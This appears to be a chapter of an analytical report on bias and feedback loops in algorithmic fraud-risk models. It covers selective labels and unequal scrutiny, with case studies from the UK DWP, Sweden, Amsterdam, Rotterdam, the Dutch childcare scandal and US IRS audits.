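In the third version of the argument, officials review every type of claim and the agency calculates error rates correctly, but the review results are skewed. Suppose 10% of claims in each group are wrong, and officials review 250 claims from each. They catch 60% of the errors in Group A and 40% of those in Group B, perhaps because A's claims involve records that are easier to check. They find 15 errors in A and 10 in B, so the recorded error rates are 6% and 4%.

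More reviews will not close this gap, because the recorded rates stay at 6% and 4% however many claims officials open. If the agency allocates reviews in proportion to the recorded rates, Group A gets 60% of them every year, which is unfair but stable. If the agency allocates reviews by the number of errors found, without dividing by the number of reviews, the bias compounds. Group A's share goes from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77% and 84% in four rounds, although the groups are identical. Ensign and colleagues' correction would bring the share back only to 60%, because it recovers the rates at which officials find errors, not the true rates.

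The split can also grow in an agency that does divide errors found by reviews, if officials search harder where they expect to find errors. Suppose the first year's results lead them to catch 70% of the errors in Group A and only 35% of those in Group B. The recorded rates become 7% and 3.5%, and Group A's share rises to 67%. Drouen and colleagues found that no Dutch agency had checked whether officials search flagged files harder.

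Estimating the true rate requires dividing again, this time by the share of errors that officials catch. Both 6% divided by 0.6 and 4% divided by 0.4 give 10%. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) did this for crime by dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate. They used national surveys of victims and drug users to estimate how many offences of each kind led to an arrest in each demographic group. They then added simulated offences to arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to represent those the police had missed.

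Researchers applied four risk scores that courts and prisons use to 10,000 people. Among people with similar arrest records, the scores rated Black people 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people. Among people with similar estimated offences, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points. The exact size of the gap depends on applying national surveys to one county, and on how the researchers assigned the simulated offences. But the comparison by arrests treated the arrest records as accurate, so it could not detect any bias in them.

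Benefit agencies would find this correction difficult, because no survey measures how many errors officials miss when they review a claim. They could estimate this by having a second official repeat some reviews more thoroughly. The problem is probably worse for some kinds of error than for others. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) cites limited evidence that unequal enforcement has little effect on arrests for violent crime, but gives reasons to think it matters for minor offences. By analogy, an undeclared pension that appears in tax records should be equally easy to find in anyone's claim, but whether two people live together as a couple is a matter of judgement, and officials may judge some households more strictly.

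Recording errors that don't exist can also skew the results. The IRS counts many audits as finding an error because the taxpayer never replied. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong in both Group A and Group B, and officials judge every reply correctly, but 20% of people in Group A don't reply, against 5% in Group B. If the agency counts every failure to reply as an error, it will record errors in 28% of Group A's reviews (the 20% who didn't reply, plus a tenth of the other 80%) and 14.5% of Group B's. A model trained on these results would flag people who are unlikely to reply.

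### Payment fraud, where the blocked cases stay unverified

Like lenders, banks that screen for fraud lack outcomes for the cases they turn away, whereas a welfare agency lacks them for the cases it lets through. A fraud that gets through eventually produces a loss or a complaint, but a bank that blocks a payment or an account may never find out whether the customer was honest.

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) write in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that it is nevertheless common practice to train later models on the blocked cases as if they were proven frauds. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 account applications, of which 100 are fraudulent. A model that blocks 5% of the honest applications and half the fraudulent ones will block 495 honest applications and 50 frauds. If the bank labels them all as fraud, 91% of its 545 recorded frauds will be honest applications.

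Pombal and colleagues simulated the consequences with more than 500,000 real applications to a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained a series of models over four monthly steps, each time adding the applications the previous model had blocked to the data as frauds. They set every model to block 5% of honest applicants, and the recorded rate stayed at about 5%. But the true share of honest older applicants blocked rose from 8% to 30%, and the gap between age groups widened. Setting a separate cut-off for each group, a common way to equalise such rates, didn't reliably prevent this, because the bank had to choose the cut-offs using the same false labels. Dropping the oldest data brought the recorded and true rates closer together but widened the gap between age groups.

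A bank therefore tends to overestimate the fraud among people it has turned away. A welfare agency that records unanswered letters as errors likewise overestimates the errors among some of the claims it flags, and it also misses the errors in claims it never opens.

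## What random comparison groups show about accuracy

A hit rate is evidence that a model works only if it is higher than the rate for randomly selected cases. Few agencies publish both figures, but DWP gives a direct comparison for its advances model. Sweden's social insurance agency said its models beat random selection but would not release the results. In Amsterdam, a model found problems about as often as the staff it replaced but led to more investigations.

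A high hit rate does not by itself show that cases were selected well. Targeted Case Review corrected many wrong claims, but at first it found errors about as often as DWP's random samples did, so its method of choosing cases had added nothing. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reports that in 2023 Jonathan Djanogly, an MP, asked why DWP was paying for a project that did no better than random choice. Neil Couling, the official in charge, replied that artificial intelligence could get a higher hit rate.

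### The UK model for benefit advances

DWP's fairness assessment of July 2025 covers the model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances, in the year to March 2025. Staff reviewed requests that the model had flagged, mixed with a random sample, and DWP counted a flag as correct if the employee refused the payment. The refusal rate was 2.9 times higher among flagged requests than in the random sample.

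The mixing makes this a fairly strong test, because staff who don't know which requests the model referred can't search those files harder. If they miss a third of the frauds, they should miss about a third in both groups, so the ratio between the groups should stay about the same.

It is less clear how DWP drew the sample, which it says combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, the ratio could never exceed 2. For example, if 40% of high-risk requests and no low-risk ones were fraudulent, 20% of the sample would be fraudulent, which is half the high-risk rate. A ratio of 2.9 is possible only if DWP took the same percentage of each group, say 1%, or reweighted the results afterwards. Either method would make the sample represent all the requests the model scored.

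Five months later, however, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told MPs that the department had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, and that it infers the level from its wider fraud statistics. This is hard to reconcile with the control group, which should produce such an estimate. The group may be too small, or a quick review before payment may miss frauds that a full enquiry would find.

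Even if the ratio is right, recall also depends on how many requests the model flags, which DWP withholds, saying that disclosure could hamper crime prevention. About 7,000 rejections in three years is about 2,300 a year. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year. The table uses a million requests, 2,300 correct flags and a ratio of 2.9 to calculate the remaining figures for three guesses at the number of flags.

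| Requests flagged | Hit rate | Share of all requests that are fraudulent | Frauds missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23% | 7.9% | 77,000 | 3% |
| 50,000 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 13,600 | 14.5% |
| 200,000 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1,700 | 58% |

The model is three times better than chance in both rows. In the top row, it is often right about the people it flags but misses nearly all the fraud. In the bottom row, it catches most of the fraud, but about 99 in 100 of the people it flags are honest. A government could defend either result, but would need very different arguments.

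DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25, or at most 7.5% of the £0.8 billion it paid out. That range leaves all three rows roughly possible. The model directly saves at most about £1.7 million a year, so it could be stopping anywhere from under 3% of the fraud that reaches it, if the true loss is near £60 million, to almost all of it, if the loss is near zero.

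DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud since 2020, when the National Audit Office reported around 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months. Schofield attributes a much larger share of the prevented fraud to DWP's controls as a whole. The model may also deter some people from attempting fraud, but nobody has measured this effect.

DWP includes low-risk requests in its random sample partly to monitor fraud the model misses, but the 2025 assessment doesn't report what share of those requests turned out to be fraudulent. With that share and the number of flags, an outsider could work out which row of the table is closest to the truth.

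### Who the advances model flags

DWP carried out an earlier fairness analysis in February 2024 and told Parliament only that it raised no immediate concerns, according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The legal charity later obtained the analysis under freedom of information rules. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

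The 2025 assessment gives figures for fewer characteristics protected by equality law. Age is the only one it measures, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered DWP's equality questions. DWP also compared claimants by nationality, by whether they claimed as a couple and by whether they reported an illness, but it warns against treating these as substitutes for race, marital status or disability.

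Each figure in the next table is a ratio to a comparison group. People aged 55 to 65, for example, were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as people aged 35 to 44, and flags on them were 0.58 times as likely to be correct.

| Claimants | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
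| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44. But they made up only 0.1% of the data, because they can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits.

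DWP judged these results by whether the two ratios for a group moved in the same direction. It was satisfied with the results for young claimants because the model flagged them more and was right about them more often. It accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for older claimants, whom the model flagged more and was right about less often.

This test doesn't account for the size of the gaps. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1, but a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single person. That is worse than the result for people aged 55 to 65 that DWP promised to fix. The higher hit rate for young claimants may mean the model still flags too few of them. These hit rates are averages over all flagged requests, so they don't show how the borderline ones turned out. But gaps this wide suggest that the model overestimates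 the risk for some groups and underestimates it for others.

The result for non-UK nationals is the hardest to interpret. The model flagged them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its flags were correct about equally often for both groups. Non-UK nationals' requests may be fraudulent about twice as often. Or the two groups may commit fraud equally often, with the model catching about twice the share of it among non-UK nationals, as in the earlier example of two groups with identical hit rates. Results for flagged requests fit both explanations. DWP could distinguish between them by breaking down its random sample by nationality, if the sample is large enough, but the 2025 assessment compares groups using only flagged requests.

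DWP kept the model but said it would retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It pointed out that a wrong flag usually does the claimant little harm, since the median flagged request that staff approved was paid a day later than an unflagged one. A day's delay is much shorter than the months of checks in some other reviews, although the median doesn't show the longest waits. In July 2026 the department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

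The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, also looked at the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that classified information from DWP satisfied the IMA that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. The IMA took no further action. But a model can flag foreign nationals more often without using nationality if it uses something correlated with it, such as a short history in Britain, so the IMA's finding does not explain the 2.27 ratio.

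### Sweden's parental benefit

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine learning model to choose which applications to review for temporary parental allowance, which compensates parents who stay home from work with a sick child. In 2018 the agency's supervisory body, ISF, reported that the model did not ensure equal treatment. Försäkringskassan rejected the finding.

Försäkringskassan repeatedly refused to give the underlying data to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, which then got the same dataset from ISF. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes the dataset. In 2017 Försäkringskassan investigated 6,129 of about 977,730 applicants, of whom 1,047 were chosen at random and 5,082 by the model. The dataset recorded whether investigators found a mistake in each case.

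Lighthouse Reports used the random group to estimate how often each group makes mistakes, and compared this with the model's choices.

| Applicants | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood of a flag if the application is correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree | Degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
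| Below median income | Above median income | nearly 3 | over 3 | 1.09 |

In the random group of 1,047 people, about 460 men and 587 women, women made mistakes no more often than men. But if around a fifth of applications contain a mistake, samples of this size can miss a real difference of up to about five percentage points. Women might therefore make mistakes somewhat more often than men, perhaps 25% of the time compared with 20%.

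A more serious complication is that the model picked only about 0.5% of applicants. Two groups can make mistakes equally often on average but differ among the riskiest 0.5%, in which case a good model would flag more people from one group. If that explained the result for women, flags on women should have been right as often as flags on men, but they were right slightly less often. The model therefore apparently overestimated women's risk, though by much less than the 1.5 ratio alone suggests.

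For the other three groups, the hit rates show the opposite pattern. Investigators found mistakes more often among flagged people with a foreign background than among flagged people with a Swedish one. An agency that cares only about finding mistakes could take this as a reason to flag even more people with a foreign background. Yet applicants with a foreign background who have done nothing wrong are 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as their counterparts with a Swedish background. More data would not settle which standard to use, because one concerns whether flags are equally reliable for every group and the other concerns whether honest people in every group are equally likely to be investigated.

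Försäkringskassan responded to the investigation by saying that its models are more accurate than random selection, and that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them because a human investigator always decides. Lighthouse Reports gives the hit rates as ratios between groups, and the agency did not supply the comparison with random selection that would support its accuracy claim.

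The agency uses another random sample to estimate fraud, and caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of those applications. At that rate, a model can be at most about five times as accurate as random selection, because every flag would then be correct. If the 20.2% also held in 2017, about 197,000 applications contained a mistake, and the 5,082 flags could have caught at most 2.6% of them.

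The sample measured mistakes, but the agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating intent. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. Lighthouse Reports calculated that with a four-day threshold, the share would be just over 6%. The agency used its rule to claim that fraud accounts for SEK 800 million of the SEK 1.3 billion (about €113 million) it wrongly pays out each year under this benefit. In 2022 it investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud and sent 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These numbers understate fraud because courts require strong proof, while the two-day rule may overstate it.

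### The Swedish equal-treatment test

After the ISF report, Försäkringskassan wrote its own procedure for testing its models. The agency first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the flagged cases. The model fails this step if the share has doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. The agency runs a second test only for groups where the model fails the first. It compares the group's share of the flagged cases with its share of the correct flags, and a gap of more than 10 points counts as a failure. The agency's legal department then decides whether to use the model anyway.

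Lighthouse Reports applied both steps to the 2017 data. Only the result for people with higher education failed the first step, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second step. Under this procedure, the agency could have kept the model unchanged.

The model passed both steps because the thresholds were loose. Women were 56% of the random sample and, if the model flagged them 1.5 times as often as men, about 66% of the flagged cases. That is a difference of 10 points, and the first step allowed 30. Lighthouse Reports calculated that this step would let the model select nearly four times as many women as men. To fail the second step, men's hit rate would have had to be about 1.5 times women's, but it was 1.08 times.

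Försäkringskassan dropped the model for reasons that had little to do with its measured accuracy. The Swedish data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the system during the inspection. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the authority then closed the case without ruling on whether the system had been lawful. A spokesperson said the agency had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. The agency had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now report absences to it and it expects those reports to be relatively accurate. An employer's record can show whether a parent was at work on a given day, while the model could only estimate the likelihood of a mistake from what other parents had done.

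### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. The city wanted its Smart Check model to lead to fewer investigations of social assistance applications, and a higher share of rejections, than staff achieved alone. Unlike the Swedish agency, the city gave journalists documents and code when they asked, and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) is based on this material.

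Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about an applicant, excluding gender and nationality, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Amsterdam trained it on past investigations, and it learned to predict whether an official would think an application worth investigating, a judgement made before anyone has established an error. The city conceded that this label left room for interpretation. A correct flag in Amsterdam is therefore weaker evidence of error than one in Sweden, where investigators had found an actual mistake.

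From the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of the model, one can work out how it compared with chance.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Hit rate | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Share of all applications worth investigating | 47% | 60% |
| Hit rate compared with chance | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

A random draw from the same data would have achieved almost the same hit rate as the 60% or more shown here. The base rates in the third row are not published but can be calculated from the other figures. They are far above the roughly 7% of the city's benefit population that staff normally flagged, so the data can't be a cross-section of applicants. The data look more like the training data, in which over half the cases were worth investigating. With base rates that high, no model could have had a hit rate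 more than about twice that of random selection.

The first version also wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens. The city corrected this by changing the weights of the training cases. Among cases that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to others. It did the reverse for cases that needed no investigation. In a new test, the model wrongly flagged about the same share of both groups.

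The city then used the corrected model on all new applications in a pilot in the summer of 2023. According to Çapkurt, it flagged 408 applications, or 26% of the total, which is a lot for a system meant to reduce investigations. Lighthouse Reports attributes this partly to a cut-off that suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants, which the city could have fixed by raising it. The share of flagged applications that deserved investigation was almost the same as staff had achieved.

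The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Some of this may be chance, since there were only 408 flags. If about half of those were wrong, chance could easily produce a gap of that size between women and men. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the pilot.

Accounts of the pilot differ. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes its results as positive on the measures the city had chosen, and says the project ended because of concerns in the city council, which a panel representing benefit recipients shared. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had believed that promising early results vindicated the approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. Nobody can resolve the disagreement properly, because the model replaced staff screening for the whole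 pilot. The city could compare it only with earlier results from other applicants. If the city had left a random half of the applications to staff, it could have compared the hit rates of the model and the staff over the same summer.

### Chicago's complete record

Because Chicago eventually inspects every restaurant, the city's own test, described earlier, also allows a comparison with chance. Inspectors visiting in random order would find 50% of the establishments with critical violations in the first half of their visits. The model's order found 69%, about 1.4 times as many, and the inspectors' usual order found 55%, slightly more than chance.

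Chicago's ratio is much lower than DWP's 2.9, but the two aren't comparable. A selection that covers half of all cases can be at most twice as good as chance, while one that covers 1% could be a hundred times as good if wrong cases are rare enough. Chicago's figure also shows how much the model missed, because the remaining 31% of establishments with critical violations were in the half it ranked lower.

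The 1.4 figure probably overstates how well the model recognises a dirty kitchen. Kannan and colleagues found that some groups of inspectors cite critical violations far more often than others. A model with data on which inspector tends to visit a restaurant can therefore predict what the inspector will record without much information about the food. Having results for every restaurant solves the problem of hidden cases, but it doesn't correct for inconsistency between inspectors.

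### How often agencies measure accuracy

Of the welfare agencies above, only DWP has published a comparison between flagged cases and a random group drawn over the same year, and it published the ratio without the two rates used to calculate it. It runs a control group alongside the model, so it could repeat the measurement every year. A control group would also be the obvious way to check whether the model it is now testing for Targeted Case Review does better than random sampling.

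Försäkringskassan had random samples too, but it refused to disclose results for any year after 2017, how many people its models had flagged, or whether it had trained them on random samples. It said disclosure would help people cheat. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a model's inputs secret, but it is much harder to see how a fraudster could use the hit rates of two groups of applicants. The agency also did not explain how anyone could use fairness results for characteristics that applicants can't change.

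Elsewhere, basic tests are missing. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and the city of Rotterdam said it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Journalists obtained working versions of both models and could enter invented claimants to see whose scores rose, but Lighthouse Reports never got the results of the investigations that the models prompted. Without those results, outsiders can show that either model scores one kind of person higher than another, but not whether the difference is justified.

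## Whether unequal scrutiny persists or grows in real systems

Simulations show how a model could keep sending officials back to the same people, and comparisons with random samples show that some real models flag certain groups far more than others. Neither shows that real systems have become more unequal over time. People who warn about feedback loops may mean that a model inherits unequal scrutiny from its training data, that the inequality persists from year to year, or that it grows each time the agency retrains the model.

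Researchers can test for inherited unequal scrutiny at a single date by comparing the training data with a random sample of the same population. To show that it persists, they need measurements from at least two dates. To show that it grows, they need measurements across several retrainings and have to rule out other causes, such as new rules or staff cuts. Most of the published evidence comes from a single date.

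### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam pays social assistance to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it introduced a machine learning model, built by the consulting firm Accenture, that scored each of them for the risk of an unlawful payment. According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), the model selected up to a third of the people the city investigated each year until 2021.

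The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and the length of their last relationship. It passed these through 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions. Each tree corrected for the errors of the trees before it, and together they produced a score between 0 and 1. The city typically called in the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores, leaving out some it had recently examined.

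Rotterdam trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. About half were labeled "fraud", which covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. According to internal documents cited in Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, only about 21% of a random sample of recipients had broken a rule.

The city had chosen some of these people at random and others by theme, such as all the men in one postcode. Lighthouse Reports also lists anonymous tips as a reason for selection. Once the model was in use, the data also included people it had selected. The city would not give details of its selection methods.

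Some methods of selecting cases turn up far more violations than others. In Rotterdam in 2022, investigators found a violation in 29% of the cases that residents had reported and 47% of those that colleagues or other agencies had reported, but in 13.8% of routine re-examinations (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Beantwoording technische vragen commissie WIOSSAN*).

Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but in the training data 80% of the women come from residents' reports and 20% from routine re-examinations, and the shares are reversed for men. At the 2022 rates, 26% of the women in the data and 17% of the men would have a violation on record. A model trained on these data would score women higher only because neighbours had reported more of them. Rotterdam's description of its methods mentions random draws, themes and the model but not tips, so tips may have mattered less than this example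 suggests. Theme checks can skew the data in the same way.

None of the 2022 rates reaches 50%, so cases like these could not produce training data in which half the people had broken a rule. Either investigators found far more violations in earlier years, or the city kept a larger share of the unlawful cases than of the lawful ones when it assembled the data. Keeping more unlawful cases evenly across groups would have raised everyone's score without changing the ranking much.

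People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients, so representative data would have included about 880 of them, but there were only 52. Yet age influenced the score nearly three times as much as any other input. Scores fell with age across the whole range, so the model didn't learn the pattern from those 52 people alone. But a violation rate estimated from 52 people can easily be wrong by 14 percentage points in either direction, and this age group had the highest scores.

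### What the tests on the model found

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model, and the city accidentally disclosed the training data in the source code of some charts. The journalists used the model to score the people in the data and counted how many from each group had scores in the top tenth. Then they changed one characteristic for everyone in copies of the data, for example by making everyone a woman, and compared the scores. This separated the effect of that characteristic from the effects of others that often accompany it.

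People who had not met the city's Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in the top tenth as those who had, and still more than 1.5 times as likely when everything else about them was the same. Parents were over-represented by a factor of 1.7. Having one child accounted for a factor of only 1.09 by itself, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as a past relationship. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

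The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) shows how the effects of personal characteristics add up. Its example starts with a typical 30-year-old man, who ranks 16,815th on a list of 30,000. Everyone above 27,000 risks an investigation. Changing the man to a woman adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, being single after a long relationship adds 3,267, and struggling to pay bills adds 1,959. Together, these changes bring the person to about 28,700.

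Some of the model's inputs recorded how caseworkers had treated a person rather than what the person had done. The model used 54 caseworker assessments of subjects such as appearance and attitude. In the field for general remarks, any comment counted as 1 and a blank as 0, so praise affected the score in the same way as criticism. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes.

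Rotterdam declined to release investigation results by group, so the tests can't show whether these differences were justified. People with poor Dutch may well have broken the rules more often. The city says many violations happen because recipients must immediately report small changes in their lives, through a process many don't understand. The journalists also had to run their tests on the unrepresentative training data, though an artificial dataset modelled on it gave mostly similar results.

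Rotterdam is good evidence that a city's selection methods can skew its training data, and that a model trained on such data can score vulnerable people higher. But nobody has traced a particular disparity in the scores to a particular skew in the data. The city planned to train a replacement model only on people it had selected at random, so that bias in its earlier methods would not carry over (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage*, 2023).

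### Whether Rotterdam's model fed on its own results

Rotterdam rebuilt the model every year using the latest investigation results, according to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms. This meets the main condition for a feedback loop, which is that the results of the model's picks return to its training data. In June 2021, in response to questions from two members of parliament, the government replied that according to the city the algorithm was not self-learning (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet*, 2021). That doesn't rule out a loop, because the results still returned to the training data when city staff started each rebuild.

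Several features of the system probably weakened any feedback loop. Most investigations came from other selection methods, and the city skipped some people it had recently examined. According to the city, the official re-examining a person did not know how that person had been selected, and so had no reason to search flagged files more closely. The inputs also changed, with only 70% the same in the 2017–18 and 2020–21 versions.

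The training data allow a rough check of whether a feedback loop explains the high scores that the last version of the model gave young people. If the model picked about 1,000 people a year, its earlier versions could have supplied around 3,000 of the 12,707 training cases. If those versions had also ranked young people highest, the data should have included far more than 52 young people. Either the earlier versions did not favour young people or few of their picks reached the data, and in both cases a loop is an unlikely explanation.

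Lighthouse Reports tested only the version of the algorithm that the city used in 2020 and 2021, and warned that earlier versions might have given different results. Its investigation therefore provides no evidence that the disparities persisted or grew from one version to the next. Some people did come under repeated scrutiny. The Pulitzer Center reported that Pepita Ceelie was investigated in 2015 and 2021, and neither investigation found any wrongdoing. The algorithm selected her for the second investigation, but it did not exist at the time of the first.

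Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *Gekleurde technologie* in April 2021. The report warned that the model could produce biased outcomes, for example by using low literacy, which can stand in for a person's origin. It said the city had done too little to guard against this. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

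The city later said that the model had led to a higher share of stopped benefits and repayment demands from 2018 to 2021 than random or themed selection. According to internal documents, its accuracy was 50% above random selection. If that refers to the hit rate, and the random rate was 21%, 1,000 picks would include about 315 people who had broken a rule and 685 who had done nothing wrong. A random draw of the same size would include 210 people who had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an outside expert at the AI company Hugging Face, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the city's figures are right.

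Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 and has not used it since early 2022. It then abandoned the replacement because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills were related to nationality or origin. The city began selecting cases at random, and re-examinations found violations in 13.8% of cases in 2022 and 10.6% in 2023. Some of the fall from 21% may be due to looser rules, since recipients can now accept more money from relatives and live with other adults without losing benefit. A model trained on old investigations would partly have predicted violations of rules that no longer applied.

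### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The benefits service had used a risk model to help choose which parents to check, but the scandal is not clear proof of what a feedback loop can do, because accounts of the model's role differ. The Pulitzer Center's account links the accusations closely to the model. Lighthouse Reports writes more cautiously that the model was one of several ways of selecting parents and that the extent of its role remains unclear.

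The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for using whether a parent was a Dutch national as an input. Such an input can make scrutiny unequal before the model receives any results. An agency can remove it, but a pattern learned from past investigations can persist across many inputs.

The scandal would be much stronger evidence of a loop if the service had trained the model on its wrongful accusations as confirmed errors. The model would then have learned from false labels, as a bank's model does when the bank records blocked customers as fraudsters. To measure this effect, investigators would need each version of the model and its training labels. PwC's investigators could not even reconstruct how far the scores had influenced decisions about individual families. The scandal is evidence of severe harm and unequal treatment, but not of a disparity that grew through retraining.

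### Audits of Black taxpayers in the United States

American tax audits provide better evidence of persistence. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses each person's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they are Black. It then calculates the racial gap in audit rates in two ways, one that tends to understate the gap and one that tends to overstate it.

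Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have a 90% chance of being Black and another 1,000 each have a 10% chance. Suppose also that the IRS audits 2% of Black taxpayers and 0.5% of others, so the true gap is 1.5 percentage points. It will then audit 1.85% of the mostly Black group and 0.65% of the other.

One method counts each person as partly Black and partly not, according to their probability of being Black. It gives audit rates of 1.73% for Black people and 0.77% for others, a gap of 0.96 points, which is too small because each rate includes some people of the other race. The other method divides the difference between the two groups' audit rates (1.2 points) by the difference in their probabilities of being Black (0.8), which gives the correct gap of 1.5 points. But this method overstates the gap if people in mostly Black neighbourhoods are audited more for another reason, such as low income.

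Elzayn and colleagues checked the direction of these errors on about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The errors ran in the expected directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

For 2014 tax returns, Elzayn and colleagues estimated that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, or about 1.2% to 1.7% of Black taxpayers compared with 0.4% of everyone else. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited, so the higher audit rate for EITC claimants in general can't explain the whole difference.

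To find the cause, they simulated different ways of selecting EITC claimants, using nearly 72,000 audits of returns. The IRS had chosen these returns at random, so the simulations avoided the problem of selective labels. When the simulated selection targeted overclaimed refundable credits, the stated aim of the main IRS programme for these audits, it picked Black claimants at a higher rate than others. When it targeted the most unpaid tax of any kind, it picked them at a lower rate.

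Pursuing all unpaid tax leads to audits of different people than pursuing overclaimed credits. The claimants who underreport the most tax tend to hide business income and are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns appear more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, and these mistakes inflate credits. Auditing business income costs more, but Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS would detect more unpaid tax if it pursued every kind.

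A selection method trained entirely on random audits, with no feedback, still produced a racial disparity. If the IRS stopped retraining on selected audits, much of the gap could remain, because it depends largely on what the IRS chooses to look for. The choice of target doesn't explain all of the actual gap, which was larger than the differences in overclaimed credits implied. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that records of custody and parentage may be less useful for predicting errors among some groups than others. Until 2024, the scoring model behind most of these audits also relied on patterns from past audits, so feedback may have contributed. IRS secrecy limited what the researchers could learn about the real model.

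Results were similar in other years from 2010 to 2018. This is evidence that the gap persisted, though a policy of pursuing credits would produce the same gap every year without any learning. The similarity also makes rapid growth in that period unlikely, but doesn't rule out a slow drift.

Budgets can also change who is audited. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, the number of examiners who conduct in-person audits fell by 25% to 40% between 2010 and 2019. The IRS uses these audits more for people with higher incomes, and it conducts 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail. If the share of audits that fall on poorer taxpayers rises after the number of examiners drops, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of losing staff for a feedback loop.

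### The case against a growing gap

The best direct evidence against growth in unequal scrutiny is a randomised trial of predictive policing, in which Brantingham and colleagues found no significant change in the ethnic make-up of arrests. A trial with real officers should count for more than a simulation in which researchers choose how much extra crime the simulated officers find.

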